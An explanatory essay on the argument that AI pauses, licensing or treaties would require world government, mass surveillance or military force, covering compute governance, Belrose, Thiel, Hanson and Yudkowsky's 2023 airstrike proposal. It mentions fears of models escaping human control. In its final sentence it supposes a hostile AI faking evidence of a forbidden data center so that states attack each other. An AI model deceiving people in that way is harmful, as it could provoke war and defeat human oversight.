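# The Charge That AI Pauses and Treaties Would Need Authoritarian Enforcement, 2023 to 2026

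## The proposals and the argument against them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and lately some company heads have proposed slowing, pausing or banning the development of these models, for fear that later ones could escape human control or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Critics have repeatedly objected that an effective halt would require a world government, military coercion or mass monitoring. This is an objection to the remedy, so a critic can make it and still accept that the danger is real. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made it in a 2023 online debate, which Scott Alexander summarises in *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten. In Belrose's view, most such treaties fail, and one that succeeded would involve some level of global tyranny.

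Whether that is right depends heavily on what a halt would have to control.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers build a model from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, divide the process into development and deployment. In development, engineers first design a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They then train the network on a vast amount of text and other data, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the network's predictions slightly. A training run for a frontier model uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Further training makes the model more useful, and the company then deploys it. Each answer a user receives comes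 from a much smaller computation, called inference.

Training a model takes far more chips than running it, and this difference shapes nearly every proposal for a halt. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers favour a halt. The weights of the leading openly published models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. A government that wants to prevent a model therefore has to act before the training run ends, because afterwards it would have to search for copies of the weights.

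Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records on AI hardware, lists the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

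Anyone can copy data and code, but chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients: inspectors can detect it, because large training runs need big buildings and a great deal of electricity; sellers can withhold it; officials can count it; and very few firms make it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find a single maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require (ASML), one company that fabricates almost all of the advanced logic (TSMC) and three producers of high-bandwidth memory. A site like Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest in Epoch AI's data, would be hard to hide. It has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as the usual yardstick, and draws 1,246 megawatts, enough for a city the size of San Diego.

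A compute threshold is a number of operations or chips above which a rule applies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of certain models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. These thresholds trigger duties but don't stop developers from training. A pause would use the same kind of threshold to prohibit training above it.

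A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as AI develops. As budgets grow, more models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Algorithms also improve, so developers get the same ability from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low figure, an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and at the high figure in not much more than one. To keep containing that ability, a government would have to lower the threshold at the same rate, and each reduction would bring smaller computers and more owners under the rule. Much of the dispute over surveillance is about how fast this happens and whether anyone can slow it.

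### The open letter of March 2023

The present debate began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023. The institute's founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Fortune, 2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the companies did not pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

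The text does not specify which governments would act or what they would do to a company that carried on. It does call for new regulators and for tracking highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. Requests for both state compulsion and monitoring were therefore there at the start, each in about a line.

Nine days after the letter's date, the institute's staff narrowed the proposal in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). They said the pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold. It would affect "a very small pool of actors", leave most AI research and all existing products alone, and be too short for other countries to catch up. Read this way, the pause would not have to be worldwide or need much monitoring. Alexander, writing at Astral Codex Ten, called the letter a "watered-down compromise that nobody really supported" and said people signed it to show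 support for one of several stronger, mutually incompatible positions. The letter still collected 31,810 signatures, and those positions soon became separate proposals.

The main events since then, in order:

- March 2023: the institute publishes its letter.
- March 2023: the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *TIME* for a worldwide shutdown that states would enforce by airstrike if necessary.
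- April 2023: the institute recommends regulating access to computing power, among six other measures that Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, lists.
- September 2023: the letter's six months run out with no moratorium in force.
- October 2023: the institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice endorse federal licensing of AI.
- February 2025: xAI releases Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
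- Late 2025: a new statement from the institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- November 2025: researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute publish the full text of a draft treaty.
- September 2026: the heads of several leading AI companies call for a coordinated slowdown.
- September 2026: China dismisses that call as a "Cold War tactic", in the phrase that TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports.

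### Five kinds of proposal

The proposals differ first in whose consent they need. A company can pause without asking a government or a rival. The leading lab might use its head start for safety work just before it expected to build something dangerous, and Alexander notes that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something like this. Such a pause doesn't require compelling anyone, but it also doesn't stop a rival from continuing.

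Licensing would involve only one government, whose permission developers would need before training or releasing certain models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* supports a tiered federal scheme similar to a joint proposal from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Such a law would apply only within the country, where courts and police could enforce it.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, by agreement among the companies. The most detailed plan comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that it ranges from placing outside evaluators with badges and laptops inside each lab to coordinating with authoritarian governments. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the industry's proposals depend on collaboration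 and, to an extent, on regulation. Pacing among companies would therefore quickly become something that states have to arrange.

A treaty with compute thresholds binds the states themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Grok 4 took about five hundred times as much compute as the upper limit. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility; sixteen cost about half a million dollars in 2025. This makes the training limit harder to evade, because an H100 performs at best around 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic usual for training, so sixteen would need about two years to reach the prohibited total. People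 could keep using existing models, but the draft restricts research that would make new ones more capable at the same cost.

Other proposals set different ceilings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes a metaphorical "Compute Pause Button" and puts the ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP. Two further plans in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, require licences from 10²⁵ and prohibit only runs above 10²⁷. Many existing models exceed 10²⁵, but none is known to have been trained with more than 10²⁷, so an objection to the lower ceiling may have little force against the higher one.

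The last proposal is a worldwide prohibition with no end date, though it may name conditions for lifting it. In practice, the line between a prohibition and a treaty is blurred. Scher and colleagues, for example, want their agreement to cover every country and to last, potentially for decades, until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous.

This order is a poor guide to how much monitoring each proposal requires. Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same apparatus to slow or steer AI development as to halt it, at least if it wants strong assurance that others are doing the same. A pacing agreement could be nearly as intrusive as a ban if its members checked one another's compliance. If they relied on trust instead, the agreement would hardly be intrusive, but it might not slow development.

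### The charge as an argument

Critics seldom write the whole argument out. It has five premises:

1. Reach: a halt works only if it binds everyone.
2. Force: those who refuse must be compelled.
3. Monitoring: compliance can be known only by watching whoever could break the rule.
4. Permanence: the powers created will not be given back.
5. Comparison: the result is worse than the danger averted.

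The conclusion is that nobody should attempt an effective halt. Reach, Force and Monitoring together describe an authority that can issue orders everywhere, punish disobedience and see what people are doing. Permanence makes that authority a lasting regime, when it might otherwise be an emergency measure. Without Comparison, the critic has only identified a drawback, and those who want a halt think that avoiding human extinction justifies even serious drawbacks.

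Advocates accept more of this argument than one might expect. Scher and colleagues assert Reach outright: a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China agreed to pause without global enforcement, the next contender would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. By these estimates, a pause of only six months, which the 2023 letter called for, may not need to cover the whole world.

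The proposals differ on the use of force. Scher and colleagues begin with diplomacy and sanctions and leave room for states to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project that ignores them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a deliberately pessimistic case in which NATO's members and China sign but cannot switch off one another's chips, so states comply mainly to avoid damage to their reputations. Such an agreement involves little compulsion. A critic will answer that it would not hold, and may be right, but that dispute is about what makes treaties work, and pointing to the word "halt" can't settle it.

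Monitoring depends on the technical facts above. Only a few companies and governments could break the rule if doing so took 100,000 chips, but nearly everybody could if it took one gaming computer. On Permanence, Matthew Barnett (who did not write *The Closing Window*) argued in the 2023 debate, according to Alexander's summary, that a pause might last well past its purpose and would then either collapse or need increasingly harsh international pressure to continue. On Comparison, Scher and colleagues concede that their plan opens "some pathways for authoritarian risk" but judge that risk smaller than the risk of carrying on as now.

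Alexander's own reply addresses a different part of the argument. He calls it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here", because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or by not working, and voters who dislike AI would still drop a ban that interfered with their laptops. This does not refute the five premises, which concern a halt that works. But if he is right, a campaign for a worldwide halt would probably produce a treaty too weak to tyrannise anyone, and that weakness is the more sensible thing to fear. Belrose's position allows for this, because it holds that a treaty would either fail or succeed by tyranny, but a critic cannot accuse the same treaty of both.

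### War, sovereignty and liberty

The word "authoritarian" in this debate covers at least three complaints. One is that enforcing a halt could lead to armed conflict between states. Another is about national sovereignty, a state's "complete autonomy and self-determination over its internal and external affairs" in the definition Finke quotes. The third is about personal liberty, or what a government may do to the people under it.

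A proposal can answer one of these complaints and still be open to another, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. An airstrike on a foreign data center risks a war and violates another state's sovereignty, but it need not take any freedom from the attacker's own citizens. States that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted international inspectors, which limited how they exercise their sovereignty but did not put their citizens under surveillance. A domestic licensing law doesn't infringe sovereignty or threaten anyone with war, but it does restrict what a programmer or a company may do.

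Strictly speaking, only the complaint about liberty concerns authoritarian rule. Political scientists, largely following Juan Linz, call a government authoritarian when a leader or small group holds power without real accountability. Elections cannot remove these rulers, courts cannot bind them, and they tolerate opposition only within limits they choose, though they may leave much of private life alone. A totalitarian government also tries to direct the whole of social life through a single party, an official ideology and pervasive surveillance. By these definitions, a strict licensing office that answers to a legislature and loses cases in court is not authoritarian, even if it is slow, costly and mistaken. A critic who calls it authoritarian has to show that it would escape such checks or help someone else escape them.

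"Totalitarian" is harder to justify, because inspecting a hundred data centers is far from totalitarian. Monitoring what everyone does on a home computer would come much closer, and a threshold that kept falling could lead to that. Scher and colleagues see the same possibility, which is one reason they want to restrict research into more efficient algorithms. They doubt that monitoring consumer computers is feasible, and they call it "certainly not morally desirable" even if it were.

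## Whether a worldwide halt would require a world government

Advocates of a halt mostly agree with their critics that it would eventually have to cover the whole world. PauseAI, a campaign group, argues that countries and companies will not risk their competitive advantage for long while others keep developing AI, and it wants governments to negotiate a treaty at a summit. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the 2025 draft treaty, starts from the danger of a superintelligence developed "anywhere on Earth". Critics add that only a world government could enforce a worldwide halt.

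The claim that a worldwide halt would require a world government needs its own argument, because a rule can apply in every country without a single body that can impose it. Postal rules, for example, are nearly universal, yet people don't regard the Universal Postal Union as a tyranny. A world government would differ because it could compel a state that refuses.

### What different authorities can compel

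A world government would be a single authority that makes rules for every country and can compel obedience, and no country could leave it. It could order a data center anywhere to shut down, send its own police if the owner refused, and prosecute the owner. No such authority exists. The United Nations Security Council comes closest, since it can issue binding orders, but it has to borrow troops from member states, and any of its five permanent members can veto an order.

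A treaty with an inspectorate binds only the states that join. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit declared sites, take measurements and report back. They can't arrest anyone or close a plant. If a state cheats, the agency's board can refer the case to the Security Council. A state can leave the treaty on three months' notice. Each government applies the treaty at home through its own laws. Under an AI treaty of this type, French police would enforce the rules at a data center in Lyon.

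A coalition of powerful states can pressure countries that never agreed to a halt by imposing tariffs, freezing bank assets, withholding technology and, as a last resort, threatening war. These measures punish refusal, but they don't give the coalition any right to govern, and a determined government can withstand them for decades, as North Korea's has. The coalition also has little power over its strongest members. If the United States and China led one, neither could easily make the other stay.

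Export controls need the fewest governments. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and most of the firms that design the chips or make their memory are American or South Korean, so a handful of states could refuse to sell advanced chips to any country that would not accept limits on their use. They would not need the buyer's consent. But they can't take back chips already in use, stop a government from training models on them, or prevent a large state from building its own chip industry, as China is doing.

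Governments can combine these arrangements, as the draft treaty of 2025 does. A critic who claims that a halt needs a world government therefore has to show that every combination short of a world government would let some prohibited work through, and that this work would matter. Whether it would matter depends largely on how long the halt lasts. If the treaty's drafters are right about how long other countries would take to catch up, a one-year halt could rely on an agreement between two governments, but a twenty-year halt could not.

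### Belrose's two-part argument

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), a contribution to an online debate that September, is the best-known statement of the critics' case among AI researchers. Belrose argues that governments probably can't establish a global pause, because each stands to gain great wealth and military power by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. Advocates would have to persuade every relevant government that it is very hard to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and might have only three to ten years to do it. A pause among some countries would also give the others a reason to invest more in AI, so the number of governments that had to agree would grow. Belrose expects a partial pause to push research towards countries with looser rules and less cautious developers.

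Belrose also argues that a global pause would be bad even if governments achieved it. In her view, "the global government needed to enforce such a ban" would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in itself. The essay spends only a few sentences on this and refers readers to two other contributions to the debate for the argument, one of them Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). The essay does not itself defend the claim that enforcing a ban would require a global government.

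David Manheim, who had argued for international regulation in the same debate, replied in the comments that Belrose was attacking a straw man, since nobody was proposing that a few countries stop for a while and then start again. He wanted governments to begin monitoring compute, make clear that existing laws apply to AI, and commit to building an international regime. A negotiated moratorium on systems that nobody had shown to be safe would follow. He called a totalitarian world government a "scary false alternative" and pointed out that people could have raised the same alarm about nuclear non-proliferation. Belrose did not believe that Manheim's steps would ever lead to a global moratorium, and calling a partial pause a stop-gap does not make the rest of the plan happen. That seems a fair answer to the charge of a straw man, but it does not address the question of tyranny.

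Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent if efforts at a global pause worked, and the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI at 1 to 2 percent. Manheim objected that "working" could mean either a new body above the states with military powers to stop chip production or an ordinary treaty with inspectors from several countries. Belrose replied that her figure allowed for an ordinary treaty, but that an effective pause would "very likely need global governance", and that this was the main way she expected tyranny to come about.

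Some of Belrose's readers thought that she was contradicting herself, and she added a note to say that her two objections were independent.

The two objections are consistent, but each makes the other less important as a reason not to campaign for a pause. If a campaign has a 5 percent chance of producing a working global halt, then on Belrose's figures it adds 1.5 to 2 percentage points of tyranny risk, about the same as her estimate of the risk from misaligned AI. At a 1 percent chance, it adds less than half a point. The harder a global pause is to achieve, the more Belrose's case has to rest on the damage that failed and partial pauses would do.

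Manheim challenged Belrose on this point, writing that treaties fail in different ways and few have backfired. He cited the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war. It did not prevent war, but in his view it still led to a large change. Belrose would have to reply that AI is unusual because work that stops in one country can move quickly to another. She may be right, but that is a claim about migration and competition, and it does not involve a world government.

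Whether a successful halt would be worth its risks depends almost entirely on how dangerous one thinks AI is. By Belrose's estimates, it would create at least fifteen times as much risk as it could remove. Someone who accepts her estimate of the risk of tyranny but puts the risk from AI at 60 percent could reasonably support a halt that removed most of the AI risk.

The 30 to 40 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. A global halt could happen because governments changed their minds or because somebody forced them, and only the second clearly requires a world government. But Belrose gives excellent reasons to think that nobody could force the major powers, since they want AI badly and have nuclear weapons. So in most futures where a halt works, the major powers have chosen it, perhaps after an accident. They would still want inspectors, because each would suspect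 the others of cheating, but it is much less clear that they would want a world government.

Peter Thiel argues that frightened governments might agree to too much, and his argument has reached a far larger audience than Belrose's.

### Thiel on Armageddon and the one-world state

Peter Thiel is an investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which sells surveillance and data-analysis software. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler in February 2024, he conceded that people should take apocalyptic fears about AI seriously, but proposed adding "a one-world totalitarian government" to the usual list of existential risks, and found it at least as frightening as the others.

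In an interview the Hoover Institution recorded that October, Thiel compared two descriptions of the choice. A 1946 film about the atomic bomb used the slogan "One world or none", which makes a world state sound like the only way to survive. Thiel's version is "Antichrist or Armageddon". He thinks that the two phrases describe the same choice, but that his makes both options sound bad and so encourages people to look for a third.

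Much of Thiel's argument in that interview is political and does not depend on religious belief. He argues that people who are frightened enough of a catastrophe will accept powers they would otherwise refuse, so an aspiring world ruler would benefit from talking about catastrophe constantly. A world state would have no rival, and nobody could move away from it. Thiel expects it to be corrupt and to tax heavily, "like East Germany with no escape". He does not think leaving most decisions to local governments would help, because the world state would still handle all the dangers that had justified creating it. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife draws out the same claim, that fear of collapse makes societies more willing to accept authoritarian solutions.

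The idea of the Antichrist as the final dictator comes from the religious argument, as do his slogan of "peace and safety" and the order of events. Thiel uses that order to decide which danger is worse. In the podcast he suggested that perhaps one should worry more about the Antichrist, since in the Bible the Antichrist comes before Armageddon. A reader who doesn't accept the prophecy has no reason to accept that ranking. At Hoover, Thiel gave the secular reason that everyone fears Armageddon and hardly anyone fears a world state. That is a good reason to think about world government more than people do, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

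The political argument is strong against a world state but much weaker against a treaty, because states can leave a treaty and the strongest of them remain outside one another's control. A worldwide halt would still prevent developers from moving abroad to train a forbidden model, but people who disliked their country's taxes or censors could emigrate as before. Thiel also said that stopping AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere", which is not true as long as training a dangerous model takes tens of thousands of chips.

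Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, and this time he named people. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel thinks the Antichrist is someone like this AI doomer*, he said in the first that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite opposed to all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer" (the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky). Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that in the second he called both of them and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". According to Arc, he also repeated his pairing of the two questions.

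This describes the three people only loosely. Bostrom fits best. He says in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" that a general defence against civilisation-destroying inventions would require far stronger policing and global governance, though saying what a defence would require is quite different from recommending it. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article relies on existing governments for enforcement. Thunberg is best known for telling politicians to listen to scientists.

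In the third lecture, Thiel listed "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" among the features of an Antichrist-like system, and complained that American citizens can no longer escape their own tax authorities. Governments built this system without a world state, using treaties, banking networks and the power of the United States. Thiel's fear is therefore wider than his phrase "one-world state" suggests, and he would presumably object to a coalition that policed AI through sanctions. As a criticism of halts, this wider objection is harder to dismiss, because such systems already exist. But it also implies that governments can enforce rules across most of the world without merging into one.

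*Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026, Thiel accused Pope Leo XIV, who had called for AI regulation, of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent". His worry, which doesn't depend on theology, is presumably that regulation would slow the West while China carried on. But if China can ignore the rules, they are hardly the rules of a one-world state.

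Thiel's main published piece of that summer, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, written with Sam Wolfe for First Things, argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and suspected the liberal theologian Hans Küng of playing the Antichrist's part. It mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and doesn't discuss AI regulation or treaties. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, nevertheless finds in it a portrait of the modern technology regulator, a description that fits Thiel's lectures much better than the essay.

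Lichtenberg makes two criticisms of the wider theory. One is that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses, which is true but doesn't make Thiel wrong. The other is that nobody can discuss the design of a rule in good faith with someone who thinks the people who wrote it serve the Antichrist. This seems right, and is a good reason to keep the political argument separate from the religious one. Thiel has continued to combine them. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that Thiel, lecturing in Nashville in September and October 2026, again presented efforts to rein in AI as a path to centralised control, only weeks after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had backed a slowdown.

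Thiel's remarks on trade at Hoover point to a more moderate conclusion. He wanted to keep trade treaties but have people who don't believe in free trade negotiate them, because they would hold out for better terms. By the same reasoning, governments might send people who distrust global regulators to negotiate an AI treaty, and get one with narrow powers and a way to withdraw.

### Hanson on the growing number of actors

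The economist Robin Hanson offers a better argument for the critics' premise in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026). He notes that most advocates want to regulate only a few frontier companies, and that some think a treaty between the United States and China would be enough. Hanson thinks this can't last. By his estimate, the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, with a range from threefold to thirtyfold. The number of countries, firms and other organisations that can afford to make, buy or rent powerful AI is therefore rising fast. A regulator would have to cover more of them every year, much as a compute threshold has to keep falling, and would eventually have to cover other kinds of chip as well.

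Hanson considers a regulator that monitors only the most powerful current systems. This could work if stronger AIs kept weaker ones in check. But if the rules held back the strongest systems, everyone else would catch up, and the regulator would again have more and more actors to watch. He concludes that the rules would soon have to cover "many nations", which would "in effect require a world government", because existing global regulators can scold or nudge countries but can't force them to comply.

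Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If that number falls tenfold a year, it will be 1,000 in two years and ten in four. Ten H100-class chips cost about $300,000 at 2025 prices. If the number falls threefold a year, training the same model will still take more than 1,200 chips after four years, which would cost roughly $40 million. An inspectorate could plausibly keep track of buyers at the slower rate, but at the faster rate it would have to look for a few servers in a back room.

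Hanson's figure tracks the price of using AI, but a halt on training is aimed at the people who make it. Someone who rents a model depends on a company that a government can regulate. The distinction helps advocates of a halt less than it seems to, because the estimates for training that Peter Barnett cites are no more reassuring. A better reply is that a halt would itself slow the decline, by an unknown amount, because it would stop the research and large experiments that produce much of the improvement.

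Many nations already follow common rules without a world government, so Hanson's argument also requires that some nation will refuse and that pressure from the others will fail. The growing number of nations he describes does make this more likely. If each country independently had a 2 percent chance of defying the rules, five countries would all comply about 90 percent of the time and fifty countries only about 36 percent. Real countries do not act independently, and a coalition can put much more pressure on a small latecomer than on China, so the true odds of compliance may be better. Still, Hanson has shown that the critics' premise becomes plausible if a halt lasts for many years while the cost of breaking it keeps falling.

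Readers of the post raised several objections. One thought that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race came from foolish mistakes, so extra time would help even without a breakthrough in controlling AI. When told that one could say this of any product, the reader answered that it applied to products whose own designers see a significant chance of their conquering us. Another asked why centuries of stifling bureaucracy would be worse than the collapse of civilisation. Hanson's answer to a related question partly explains the disagreement. He sees a low chance that AIs will kill all humans soon, and he would highly value a successful AI civilisation even if it had no humans in it. Few supporters of a halt share either view.

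The most common objection, which Manheim raised with Belrose and a commenter raised with Hanson, is that states already restrain nuclear and chemical weapons without a world state. Nearly every country has joined the treaties against these weapons, inspectors check compliance, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Critics answer that nuclear weapons are easier to control because they need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few plants can produce, while anyone can do some AI research at a kitchen table with a gaming PC, as another of Hanson's readers put it. This answer is weaker for chemical weapons, which a competent chemical industry can make. Belrose argues that states would give up much more by forgoing AI than by forgoing chemical weapons, because AI is far more useful. Today the production of the most advanced chips is at least as concentrated as uranium enrichment, which supports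 the comparison with nuclear weapons for as long as training needs a great many of those chips. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four built nuclear weapons. The world has lived with those exceptions, but anyone who thinks that a single superintelligence would be fatal can't accept even one exception to a halt on AI.

Hanson says little about what he would prefer. The post names legal liability as the usual way of dealing with such harms, with threats of retaliation where no law applies, and a one-line suggestion in the comments is "human and corporate liability for damages caused". Another reader pointed out that nobody can sue after an extinction. Liability also works in advance, since a company that expects to pay for accidents will try to prevent them, but no company can lose more than it owns, so the threat is weakest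 for the largest disasters. A government that would not sign a treaty is also unlikely to let foreign courts bankrupt its leading AI company, which leaves retaliation as Hanson's remedy between governments.

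## Whether enforcement would require military force

When no treaty or court binds a government, other governments can only bargain with it or threaten it. Most advocates of a halt mention threats late and briefly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, included them in his TIME article of 29 March 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Critics have quoted one clause from it ever since as proof that a halt means war.

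### What Yudkowsky proposed in 2023

Yudkowsky declined to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and he thought learning to build one safely could easily take thirty years. On those assumptions, the pause would achieve almost nothing, so he asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

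The opening steps of Yudkowsky's proposal would need only regulators and police. Governments would shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, and end every large training run. Companies also run existing models on large clusters, so taken literally, this is stricter than the draft treaty of 2025, which would let people keep using those models. Governments would then cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, at a level Yudkowsky did not specify, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms improved.

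He allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries, because he thought China had to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. He would have liked to exempt AIs trained only on biology, and never on text from the internet, but would drop the idea if it complicated anything. The rule against government and military exceptions is the hardest for a country to enforce on itself. A regulator can send officers into a company's data center but hardly into its own country's army bases, so each government would have to rely on what other governments' inspectors and spies could find.

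Yudkowsky next called for immediate agreements between countries, so that the prohibited work could not move abroad, and for a record of every GPU sold. He turned to force only after these measures. If intelligence indicated that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, its members should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He mentioned no warning, negotiation or sanctions before a strike, which made it easy to read airstrikes as the ordinary means of enforcement.

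In a separate passage about diplomacy, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should say openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing an all-out nuclear war, and that allies with nuclear weapons would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. A government can accept that risk without intending to fire first, as NATO's nuclear powers do by promising to defend Estonia against Russia.

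Over the next two days Yudkowsky clarified that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should destroy a dangerous data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. His example was a Russian cluster that Britain, the United States and China all believed could annihilate them. He said the three countries should announce well in advance what they would do, since he believed both world wars began because it was unclear what would make states fight.

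He also distinguished force by states from force by individuals. He argued that someone who shoots a city councillor over a zoning law can't excuse the shooting by calling the law violent, even though police enforce every law. He feared that calling his treaty "violence" might encourage real terrorism. So nothing in the article or the notes justifies a private attack on an AI company.

Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bind only their signatories. He also conceded that an alliance that declared its intent to strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary", but defended the idea by arguing that a plan that every country had to join voluntarily would be impossible. He expected that no one would adopt his own plan and that everyone would die.

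Press reports varied widely in how much of this they kept. Business Insider led with his call to "shut it all down" and his complaint that the open letter did not go far enough. The headline of Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is a crude but recognisable version of his ranking of the two dangers. The article itself claims he proposed that the world "threaten to nuke" countries that continue their research, which he never wrote. It also treats the United States and China as the most likely to bomb each other's data centers, although his plan depends on both of them joining. Vice printed the disputed passage in full, so a careful reader could have spotted the difference.

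### Consent, escalation and precedent

Even when read accurately, the proposal is open to serious objections. A country that never joined the treaty would face attack for something it had never promised not to do. One critic imagined Uganda building an AI to find a cure for a local disease, and foreign governments ordering it to stop or be bombed. By contrast, nobody bombed India, Israel or Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for building nuclear weapons.

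Uganda's neighbours also never agreed to bear the risk of its experiment. International law has long held that a state may not use its territory in a way that seriously injures people in another state, which would give other countries grounds to complain about a dangerous cluster. But the usual remedy is to make the state stop and pay compensation, and it requires someone to demonstrate the danger. If most of the world's AI researchers thought Uganda's cluster harmless, the argument from self-protection would be very weak.

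Most critics object that a strike could bring about the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, calls this a willingness to actually doom humanity before AI theoretically does. Vice adds that the United States shot down a mere Chinese balloon and would hardly tolerate an attack on a data center in San Antonio.

A more careful version of this argument reverses the threat. Suppose China gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or see Silicon Valley's data centers bombed. Washington would almost certainly refuse, because it would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite another ultimatum. It might well speed up its AI research and move its chips somewhere safer. China would then have to back down or start a war, and the threat would have added a risk of nuclear war without reducing the risk from AI.

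A coalition that included both countries would be much harder to defy than China alone, but it would face the same choice if the target had nuclear weapons. Whether a strike could still be worth it depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose bombing a nuclear-armed state's cluster carried a 10 percent chance of a war that killed two billion people. That is 200 million expected deaths, the same as from a 2.5 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive. If the target had a 50 percent chance of rebuilding in secret, a strike would save lives on average only if the cluster posed more than a 5 percent risk of extinction. If the intelligence about such clusters was also wrong half the time, the threshold would rise to 10 percent.

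Yudkowsky would put the risk far above that, and someone who also counted future generations would accept a strike at a lower risk. Belrose, who puts the risk from all misaligned AI at 1 to 2 percent, could never support such a strike. Even someone who thinks AI is very dangerous overall has to ask how much danger this cluster adds. And if a hostile AI already existed, it might find it easier to fake evidence of a forbidden cluster than to build one, and the fake evidence could lead humans to fight each other.

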